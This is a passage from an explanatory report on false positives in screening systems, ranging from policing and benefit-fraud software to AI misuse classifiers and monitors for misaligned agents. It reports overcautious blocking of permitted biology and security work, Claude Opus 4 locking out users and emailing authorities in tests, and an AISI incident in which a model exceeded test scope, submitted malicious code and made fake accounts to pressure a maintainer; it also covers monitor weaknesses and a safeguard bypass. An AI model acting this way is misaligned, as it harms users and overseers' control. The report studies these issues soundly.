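Pollanen proves, under several assumptions, that the best precision such a tool can achieve is lower for the heavily policed group, and calls this result a "surveillance ceiling".

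- Both groups offend at the same rate.
- Offenders in both groups have the same chance of having each sign on record, while innocent people in the heavily policed group have a higher one.
- One sign does not make another more likely, once a person's group and guilt are fixed.
- The tool counts signs and flags people above a threshold, which is higher than the share of signs that innocent people have on average.

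Pollanen's main example relaxes the third assumption by letting the signs be moderately correlated. It uses ten signs, and 3% of people in each group offend. An innocent person has a 15% chance of having each sign in one group and a 35% chance in the other.

| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
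| Precision | 64% | 11% |

The second assumption is the easiest to doubt, because heavy policing should add signs to offenders' files too. Pollanen tests this by raising the chance of each sign among offenders in the heavily policed group from 68% to 75%. Sensitivity in that group rises to about 72%, and the gap in precision narrows from roughly sixfold to fivefold. The gap would narrow further if policing added signs to offenders' files much faster than to innocent people's.

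The word "ceiling" also overstates the theorem, which compares two groups and does not put a fixed limit on either. If the signs were fully independent and the other figures stayed the same, a court that flagged only people with all ten signs would have a likelihood ratio of about 770, even in the heavily policed group. At a base rate of 3%, about 96% of those flags would be right. But the court would catch only about 2% of offenders, so the lower precision in the table is more realistic for most purposes.

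Records from Broward County, Florida, are consistent with the prediction. Black defendants there had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violent reoffending (14.2% against 4.9%). Pollanen presents this as an illustration, not as proof that policing caused the difference. The records count people as innocent if the police did not arrest them again, but whether they were arrested also depends on how closely the police were watching.

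### False alarms at school

American schools use software to scan what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. In Lawrence, Kansas, software made by Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, according to figures the Associated Press obtained in 2025. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

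A precision of about a third is far better than most systems in this field could achieve. One reason is that officials were deciding whether an incident deserved attention, and such incidents are much more common than planned attacks. For many pupils, a false alarm probably meant no more than an awkward conversation.

The Associated Press reported that classmates of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her by calling her Mexican, and that she replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans. Software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. The software identified the words correctly, but an adult who knew the children would have understood from the context that she was joking. Tennessee law required schools to report threats of mass violence to the police,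 which left the school little room to let a teacher handle it.

Hospital examinations are harder to assess. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which officials had a child examined in hospital without consent. Some of those children may have been about to hurt themselves and others may have been frightened for no reason, but the figures don't separate the two groups.

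Cameras and scanners that look for weapons make a different kind of mistake, because they misread objects. In October 2025, a camera system at a high school near Baltimore flagged a 16-year-old's bag of crisps as a possible gun. Security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal had not seen the cancellation and called for help. Armed police then handcuffed and searched the boy.

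The clearest count of false alarms from weapon scanners comes from the New York subway, where police tested a scanner model also used in schools. Over 30 days in 2024, they scanned 2,749 people and had 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.3%. They found 12 knives and no guns. At the same rate, a school with 1,000 pupils would have about 43 searches from false alarms every morning, if pupils carried similar things. Laptops and metal pencil cases could push the rate higher.

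### Michigan's 40,000 accusations of fraud

The best measurement of mass false accusation comes from a more common and less serious kind of wrongdoing, unemployment benefit fraud. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect it. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived in time, the software recorded a finding of fraud.

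The findings took effect without a trial. The agency demanded the money back, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected it by taking people's wages and tax refunds. After lawsuits and newspaper investigations, the agency re-examined its decisions from the software's first two years.

| How the agency decided | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
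|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

These figures are unusually good because the agency reviewed the accusations instead of waiting for people to appeal. But they measure only precision, and the agency was judging its own work, although it had little reason to exaggerate its errors.

Cases that involved staff had far fewer mistakes, but the staff may not account for all of the difference. The agency did not assign cases at random, so employees may have handled those with clearer evidence. Even when staff were involved, over two in five accusations were wrong.

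The harm in Michigan came mainly from the state treating silence as proof of fraud, not from the rarity of fraud. Benefit fraud is much more common than trafficking or planned violence, and a mismatch in the records was a reasonable cause for a phone call. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people whose money it had taken. If an agency used the same rule to look for a rarer crime, an even larger share of its accusations would probably be false.

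### Victims who wait

False flags also harm the people these systems are meant to protect, most directly by sending investigators after the wrong person. A worker at the Jacksonville Beach McDonald's had said the man who approached the child was a regular customer, which suggested he was local. Officers instead pursued a man who lived five hours away, leaving the man they were looking for free to approach other children.

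False flags also delay the review of other reports. Suppose a police unit can examine 100 reports a week and receives 110. After a year it has a backlog of 520, and a new report waits about five weeks to be opened. If the senders filtered out 10 reports a week that point to no crime, no backlog would form. A small improvement in precision can therefore make a large difference to a slightly overloaded unit, but very little to one with spare time.

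Long delays are documented. Police in Sweden, for example, took about five years to deal with some reports. But we can only infer that false reports made a particular child wait, because real reports and a shortage of officers also lengthen the queue. Sorting reports by urgency helps only if an urgent case looks urgent. To measure the harm, police would have to record when each report arrived, when somebody first acted on it and whether the abuse continued in between. No country in the European Commission's figures does this.

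Damage to trust is even harder to measure. Police officers may stop taking reports seriously if most of them are false, as machine operators do with alarms. A parent who has read about Mark may hesitate to photograph a rash for a doctor. A sex worker who knows that a colleague is being coerced may not tell the police if she expects them to raid the whole building. These reactions are plausible, but nobody has counted the sick children or trafficking victims who went without help because of them.

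## How do AI companies detect dangerous misuse, and what do their errors cost?

AI companies look for users who want help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks or planned violence. They face the same difficulty as banks and police forces, because almost everyone who asks about viruses, software flaws or murder has an innocent reason. But AI companies have more choice about how to respond to a flag. They can refuse to answer, pass the question to a weaker model, close the account or tell the police. A mistaken refusal usually harms the user much less than a mistaken arrest.

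### From a prompt to a police report

Screening begins with classifiers that run while the user waits. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system developed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A classifier that uses little computing power checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one, which decides whether to block the answer. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because users never notice them.

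These classifiers assess whether an answer would help somebody build a weapon, and they can do so without information about the user. Planned violence is harder to detect because it depends on what a person intends, which may not be clear from any single message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company behind ChatGPT handles such cases. Software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff then read the surrounding messages and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to colleagues for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban.

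This process depends heavily on the reviewers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* says the team is tiny and can't keep up with the disturbing messages. If so, lowering the threshold for flagging conversations would not help much by itself, because the same team would have to review the additional flags.

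### What the refusal rates count

Anthropic has published several error rates for its weapons classifiers. The first are from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), *Constitutional Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on examples that a language model wrote to fit a list of permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, for example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals.

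| Published figure | System | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percentage points | 2025 | Additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai |
| 1.5% | 2025 | False positives on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam |
| 26% | 2025 | False positives on chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level exam |
| 0.05% | 2026 | Share of live traffic flagged while the system ran without blocking anything |

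The first figure is based on about 19 additional refusals, so it is a rough estimate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry. If one conversation in 1,000 were about advanced chemistry and the classifier blocked 26% of those, those refusals would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the average. A classifier could therefore be of little use to chemists even if most users hardly noticed it.

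Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement. The comparison is loose because the 0.38% is the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, while the 0.05% is the share of traffic flagged. But the new system covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones, which should have produced more flags. When people tried to defeat it, it also held up better than the other systems tested, so the lower rate is probably not due to a laxer threshold.

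Neither figure measures how many flags were correct. If one exchange in a million were a real attempt to get help with such weapons, and the 2026 system caught all of them, one flag in 500 would be correct. Anthropic may reasonably accept that rate when a flag only blocks an answer, but such flags would be a very poor basis for reporting users to the police.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it chose to block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably benign, so that a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier triggers, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a "fallback".

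Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the company did not yet have a classifier that could reliably distinguish requests for such help from ordinary biology queries.

Users soon complained. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported on the refusals, and an Anthropic spokesperson told the publication that the company had made the safeguards too stringent. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic would make its safeguards against the development of frontier LLMs (advanced language models) visible to users, which implies that they had been hidden before. Users can't complain about a block they don't know about, so a count of complaints would miss false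 positives from hidden safeguards.

Some users may also struggle to work out what they did wrong. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on Opus 5, another Claude model, cover files, search results and everything else the model reads. A student who asks for a summary of a web page could trigger a fallback because of a paragraph they have never seen.

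In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. This reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests and removed most of the false positives. The update mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. It did least for the people who could have used the model's biological abilities most, because virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

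Anthropic defends the broad block by arguing that it would otherwise have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. By that comparison, the block left biologists no worse off, since they wouldn't have had Fable 5 in June either way, and it let everyone else use the model sooner. Biologists also still received answers from a capable model. But the argument gets weaker the longer the block lasts, because biologists fall further behind colleagues in other fields who can use the best model. It also depends on Anthropic's own tests of how dangerous the model is.

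### Biologists and security researchers

*BioFirewall* (2026) independently measured how often some Claude models refuse harmless biological work. The study asked models to screen biological sequences for hazards, some from toxins and some benign, and recorded how often they refused to engage. It did not test Fable 5's safeguards. The last two columns treat a refusal as a flag, and the final one assumes that one sequence in 1,000 comes from a toxin.

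| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Benign sequences refused | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 11.5 | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 2.2 | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Sonnet 5 refused benign sequences almost six times as often as Opus 4.8. It also refused slightly more toxins, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. A biologist using Sonnet 5 for this work would have had more than a third of their harmless requests refused, with little or no additional protection.

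Haiku 4.5 refused nothing and objected to only one sequence in the whole test. That sequence was benign, and the model rejected it for supposedly containing invalid characters. Haiku therefore had no false positives for hazards, but it missed every toxin.

The results also depend on how researchers count refusals. They can leave refusals out and judge a model only on the sequences it assessed, but the measured sensitivity is roughly ten times as high if they count each refusal as a warning. *BioFirewall* points out that a refusal doesn't show that the model screened the sequence, since it may have refused because of the subject.

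A classifier can correctly recognise that a question is about a toxin and still be wrong to treat it as misuse. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked those scientists' questions would have stopped legitimate research. Similarly, Google's software correctly detected a naked child in a father's photographs for the doctor, but the photographs weren't evidence of abuse.

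Security researchers have the same problem. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it, so Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that could serve either purpose. When a false positive blocks a defender, the flaw can stay unfixed for longer.

Matters got worse for programmers in June, when Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. It found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and concluded that the researchers had only reached routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

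Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company says this classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. If Anthropic's account is right, programmers now get more false positives so that the company can block something it considered nearly harmless. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the breach, but government testers also judged both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. The government could see the one request that got through much more easily than the many harmless ones the new classifier would stop.

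### Trusted access

Companies have responded by loosening safeguards for selected users. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. The company also says it is factoring "account trust signals" into the safeguards on its Opus models.

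Verification helps because it uses information that isn't in the prompt. Suppose 100,000 people ask questions about dangerous viruses, and ten of them want to cause harm. Blocking everyone would stop all ten but wrongly block the other 99,990. If the company instead gives access to 60,000 people it has verified as professionals, and one of the ten is among them, the number wrongly blocked falls to 39,991. Whether that is better than blocking everyone depends on how much harm that one person could do with the model.

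The people who remain blocked probably include students, independent researchers and employees of small companies that can't easily prove what they do. In security, a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them.

Credentials also confirm who somebody is but not what they intend. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in such a programme could have real qualifications and a laboratory, so they might pass a check that a hobbyist fails. A company can reduce this risk by still monitoring trusted users, but it then has to decide which of their legitimate-looking experiments are suspicious, which is the original problem with a smaller group of users.

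### Searching 1.2 billion users for a killer

Wrongly flagging a user for planning violence can harm them far more than giving them a weaker answer. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that one in 10 million of them, or 120 people, is planning serious violence, and that software screens everyone with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. Both rates are invented, and the false positive rate is optimistic. The software would flag 108 of the planners and about 120,000 people who are not planning serious violence, so about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

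No company could send all those names to the police, so people have to check them first. At ten minutes per user, this would take 20,000 hours, or a week's work for 500 full-time reviewers. If the reviewers recognised 90% of the real planners and wrongly referred 1% of the innocent users, the police would receive 97 correct referrals and 1,200 false ones. For half of the referrals to be right, the reviewers could wrongly refer only about one in 1,200 innocent users.

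If the 0.01% applied to each conversation instead of each user, and everyone had ten unrelated conversations a week, the software would flag about 1.2 million innocent people.

OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every six million weekly users (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It sent NCMEC 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 (OpenAI, *Trust & transparency*), roughly 300 times as many per quarter. OpenAI has to report abuse images, which are illegal in themselves, whereas a violent conversation may be fiction, anger or a question about the news.

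The low number of referrals suggests that OpenAI applies a strict test, but it doesn't show that the referrals are right. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as support.

One of them concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

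It isn't clear from the public reports whether the referral saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail for almost two months. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the Brazilian police had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, although they had a much more serious decision to make. For example, a message that reads like a plan could be an answer to a question in a role-playing game. Nobody has reported that this happened here, but investigators need the whole conversation to rule it out.

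### The Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before killing herself. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June without telling the police.

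The fullest account of that decision is a letter that O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. OpenAI's software had flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not refer the user to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". A company spokesperson also said overly broad referrals could cause distress and unintended harm, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack*.

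The software and the first part of the review therefore worked in this case. OpenAI did not refer the attacker because the case fell short of its threshold for referral, which it had set high partly to protect innocent users. The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, even though it had a system for detecting banned users who return.

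The decision is hard to judge without reading the messages. The reviewers made a bad mistake if the messages described a realistic attack on a real school. But if they resembled violent conversations that thousands of harmless people have every month, a rule that caught her would have sent the police to those people too. The attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about the case, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

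It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have received a report about disturbing messages eight months beforehand, from reviewers who had found no imminent plan. They might have visited her home and found a reason to act, or closed the file.

### How the rules changed

OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company considers the risk imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the attacker's account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses.

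O'Leary wrote that the work on the criteria dated to "several months" earlier, so OpenAI had probably begun it before the attack. But O'Leary's letter doesn't mention anyone reviewing accounts that OpenAI had closed under the old rules. Solomon asked for such a review in March, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the Canadian police should see it.

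Such a review could also help outsiders estimate how many innocent people the looser criteria affect for each real threat, if OpenAI published how many old cases it would refer under the new rule and the police reported what they found in each. The attack alone isn't enough to estimate this, because after eight deaths almost any rule that would have caught the attacker looks justified, even one that led OpenAI to refer 100,000 innocent people.

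Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes milder measures that the company announced in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems to be fixating on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so the limit will affect a historian of school shootings even if every classifier works perfectly.

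Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons, so the measures also depend on software that predicts users' ages. Adults misclassified as teenagers can prove their age through an outside company. OpenAI has not said how often the software makes this error. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, is supposed to cover how well the safeguards work, but the company has not committed to publishing error rates.

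BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reported that Canada's justice minister threatened new legislation if OpenAI did not change quickly. Courts may decide the matter first. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia and the local school board sued in California on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) explains that their case relies on a duty to warn the police, which no court has applied to an AI company.

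If the plaintiffs win, AI companies could pay heavily for staying silent about a real threat and little or nothing for reporting a harmless user. Banks over-report under the same incentives. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), a newspaper column by a Canadian law professor, argues instead for making companies more open about how they handle such cases. That would at least produce the figures needed to judge a reporting rule. But it would not by itself have alerted anyone in Tumbler Ridge, and the families can fairly object that statistics are a poor substitute for a warning.

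### When the model reports the user

So far, people at the company have decided whether to call the police. An AI model that can send emails could contact the police on its own. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which described the model's safety tests, reported that the model sometimes did this in experiments. When testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a computer's command line and an instruction to take initiative, it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement.

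The wrongdoing in these scenarios was flagrant by design, so they can show how readily a model reports guilty users but not how often it would report innocent ones. To measure false reports, testers would need many scenarios in which suspicious-looking files have an innocent explanation.

Even a model that wrongly reported only 0.1% of innocent tasks would make about 100 false accusations in 100,000 tasks, which could easily outnumber the real cases of fraud. A model working on one set of files can easily lack context, such as a contract in another folder that explains an odd payment. Anthropic similarly warned in the system card that this behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

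An employee who suspects fraud can ask a colleague, wait for the next invoice or consult a lawyer. A model could do some of this if its developers trained it to raise concerns with the user or a person in charge before contacting anyone outside. This would be safer for innocent users but could also warn guilty ones.

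## Can monitors find rare misaligned behaviour in AI models?

A model that emails the police on its own initiative may be doing something neither its user nor its developer intended. Developers also worry about models that delete files, leak passwords, cheat on a task or lie about what they have done. They use monitors to pick out runs (a run is everything a model does on one task) for closer review.

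### What monitors read

Many models now work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as email and a command line. A monitor can read an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the messages it sends. It can also read the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they act. Developers now commonly use a second language model to review the actions, the chain of thought or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

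Other monitors read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers set the weights using examples labelled honest or deceptive.

Each source of evidence has a weakness. A model's actions show what it did but often not why. Its chain of thought shows its real reasons only if the model writes them down. Its internal activity might reveal reasons that it never writes down, but someone has to interpret that activity.

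Some monitors look for sabotage, data theft, cheating, or attempts to deceive or manipulate users. Others look for agents that an attacker has hijacked by hiding instructions in a web page or email. A hijacked agent isn't misaligned in the usual sense, since the attacker supplies the goal, but its actions can look much like a misaligned model's.

### Precision when misbehaviour is rare

The most careful work on base rates is *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, in which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven published evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. They then tested several detectors and calculated their precision at much lower attack rates.

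One detector uses the tools an agent called and simple features such as the number of steps. Its AUC was high, at 0.879, but AUC does not account for how rare attacks are. The detector caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of other runs. If 2% of runs are attacks, 1,000 runs produce about 15 correct flags and 188 false ones, or 12.2 false flags for every correct one. If 0.1% are attacks, only one flag in 250 is correct.

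The result also depends on which harmless runs a test includes. This detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are harder to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

Using a language model as the monitor did not reliably help. Meta's AlignmentCheck has a language model read the user's request and the agent's actions, then judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 31% on another. If 2% of runs were attacks, 32% of its flags would be correct on the first benchmark and 5% on the second. A company can't tell from these results which figure would apply to its own agents.

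In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on coding agents that go "rogue", for example by stealing data, planting backdoors or destroying files. Their best monitor used GPT-4.1-mini to check each step before it took effect. It caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. They calculate that if 8.1% of all runs were rogue, 60% of the flagged runs would be rogue. That share would fall to about 15% if 1% of all runs were rogue, and to about 1.7% if 0.1% were.

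The 5.6% false positive rate comes from six false flags in 108 clean runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.6% to 11.6%. At a 0.1% base rate, precision would then be between 0.8% and 3.5%.

The runs in this dataset are also short, averaging about 13 steps. If the monitor made mistakes at the same rate on each step, independently of the others, a harmless run of 200 steps would have a 60% chance of at least one false flag. Agents now often work on tasks that would take a person a day or more, so a false positive rate measured on short runs can be far too low for longer ones.

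A flag can also count as correct for the wrong reason. Felicia and colleagues tested a monitor that searches the text for 847 suspicious patterns. It flagged 86% of rogue runs, but on average it did so five steps before the agent did anything wrong, in response to ordinary code. These flags counted as true positives because the runs later turned rogue. The monitor also flagged 78% of clean runs, so a flag did little to distinguish rogue runs from clean ones.

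Manipulation is harder to recognise than sabotage. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied answers that covertly steer the user, for example by promoting a product or inventing a consensus. When they told GPT-4.1 which kind of manipulation to look for, it wrongly flagged 10% of innocent answers and missed 12% of manipulative ones. When they asked only whether an answer was manipulative in any way, these rates rose to 19% and 20%. The second setting is closer to real monitoring, because developers don't know in advance how a new model will misbehave.

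In the second setting, the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer innocent answers (10%) than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative ones (27%). OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged only 3% of innocent answers but missed 52% of manipulative ones, while Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 66% and missed 2%.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models in *AutoMonitor-Bench* on 3,010 examples, half of which showed misbehaviour. They found that models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). The correlation is moderate, so some monitors could still be better than others on both counts. Asking monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts helped them catch explicit safety violations but also sharply increased false alarms in that category.

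*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task, in which the monitor has to predict misconduct from the harmless-looking steps that precede it. In one example, an agent prepares to favour certain university applicants by making changes to the admissions criteria that each seem reasonable. GPT-5.4 flagged no harmless cases but missed 31% of those that led to misconduct. Google's Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but it wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless cases, a rate inferred from its published precision.

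The table applies two base rates to the error rates from these tests.

| Monitor | Test | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at a 1% base rate | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector using tools and simple features | Abbasi and colleagues | 77% | 19% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, first benchmark | Abbasi and colleagues | 88% | 4% | 19% | 2.3% |
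| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, second benchmark | Abbasi and colleagues | 87% | 31% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Felicia and colleagues | 95% | 5.6% | 15% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4, not told what to look for | Srivastav and colleagues | 73% | 10% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| o3, not told what to look for | Srivastav and colleagues | 48% | 3% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | *PreAct-Bench* | 86% | about 14% | 5.9% | 0.6% |

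The tests differ too much to rank the monitors, but at either base rate, each monitor's false flags would far outnumber its correct ones. The table omits GPT-5.4's result on *PreAct-Bench* because even a test with no false flags in 1,000 harmless cases would allow a true false-positive rate of up to 0.3%, by the rule of three. At a base rate of 0.1%, the precision could then be as low as 19%.

### How rare is misbehaviour?

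*PreAct-Bench* reports precision of 100% for GPT-5.4 and 35% for Gemma at a base rate of 8%, which it calls realistic. But the 8% is an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that this is not the rate at which models misbehave and uses it as the closest proxy.

How often people ask for something bad is a poor proxy for how often a model does something bad that nobody asked for. If a model acted against its users in one task out of twelve, they would soon notice even without a monitor.

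StepShield's 8.1% has no better basis, because it is the share of rogue runs that Felicia and colleagues put in their larger test set. They call it conservative because other benchmarks report failure rates of 24% to 82%, but researchers chose those benchmarks' tasks because agents might do harm in them.

There is probably no single base rate of misaligned behaviour, because a model can behave well in nearly all its work and badly in one kind of situation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and that these actions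 affected real people and organisations.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

If StepShield's best monitor worked equally well in a setting with a 21% base rate, about 82% of its flags would be correct. A developer who knows which situations are risky can therefore gain more by monitoring those closely than by improving the monitor. But this would miss misbehaviour in situations nobody thought were risky.

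### Misbehaviour made to order

Researchers need examples of misbehaviour to measure a monitor's sensitivity, and they have few real ones. Felicia and colleagues explain that companies cannot release their logs and that genuine rogue runs are too rare for statistical analysis. The team therefore had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write pairs of rogue and clean runs based on incident patterns, some of which the team had seen in real use. GPT-5-mini wrote the cases for *PreAct-Bench*. Srivastav and colleagues used prompts to make two small models manipulative, and Yang and colleagues planted misleading hints and loopholes in many of their tasks.

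These labels are better than the ones for escort adverts in one respect, because the researchers know which runs they told to misbehave. But they don't know whether a model that misbehaves without being told would look the same.

A detector may learn how researchers made the examples instead of what misbehaviour looks like. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple program on the words in each run. It reached an AUC of 0.999 with no false flags on 825 harmless runs, but on a second benchmark its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. One clue it used was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the harmless training runs but only 5% of the attacked ones. The trafficking classifiers that could score well by learning city names had the same problem.

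The second benchmark had its own shortcut, because at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the benign ones. *PreAct-Bench* reports finding similar clues in its own data, such as "presented as" and "frame as" in the unethical cases, and rewriting those passages, though this could remove only the clues that were noticed.

Training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour can even make it worse at finding another. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on safety violations in code, and the share of violations it missed fell from 59% to zero. But the share of cheating cases it missed rose from 49% to 86%. In these cases, a model cheated on a coding task, for example by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. After training on all 153,581 of their training examples, Qwen3-4B still missed 70% of the cheating cases.

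### When is a false statement a lie?

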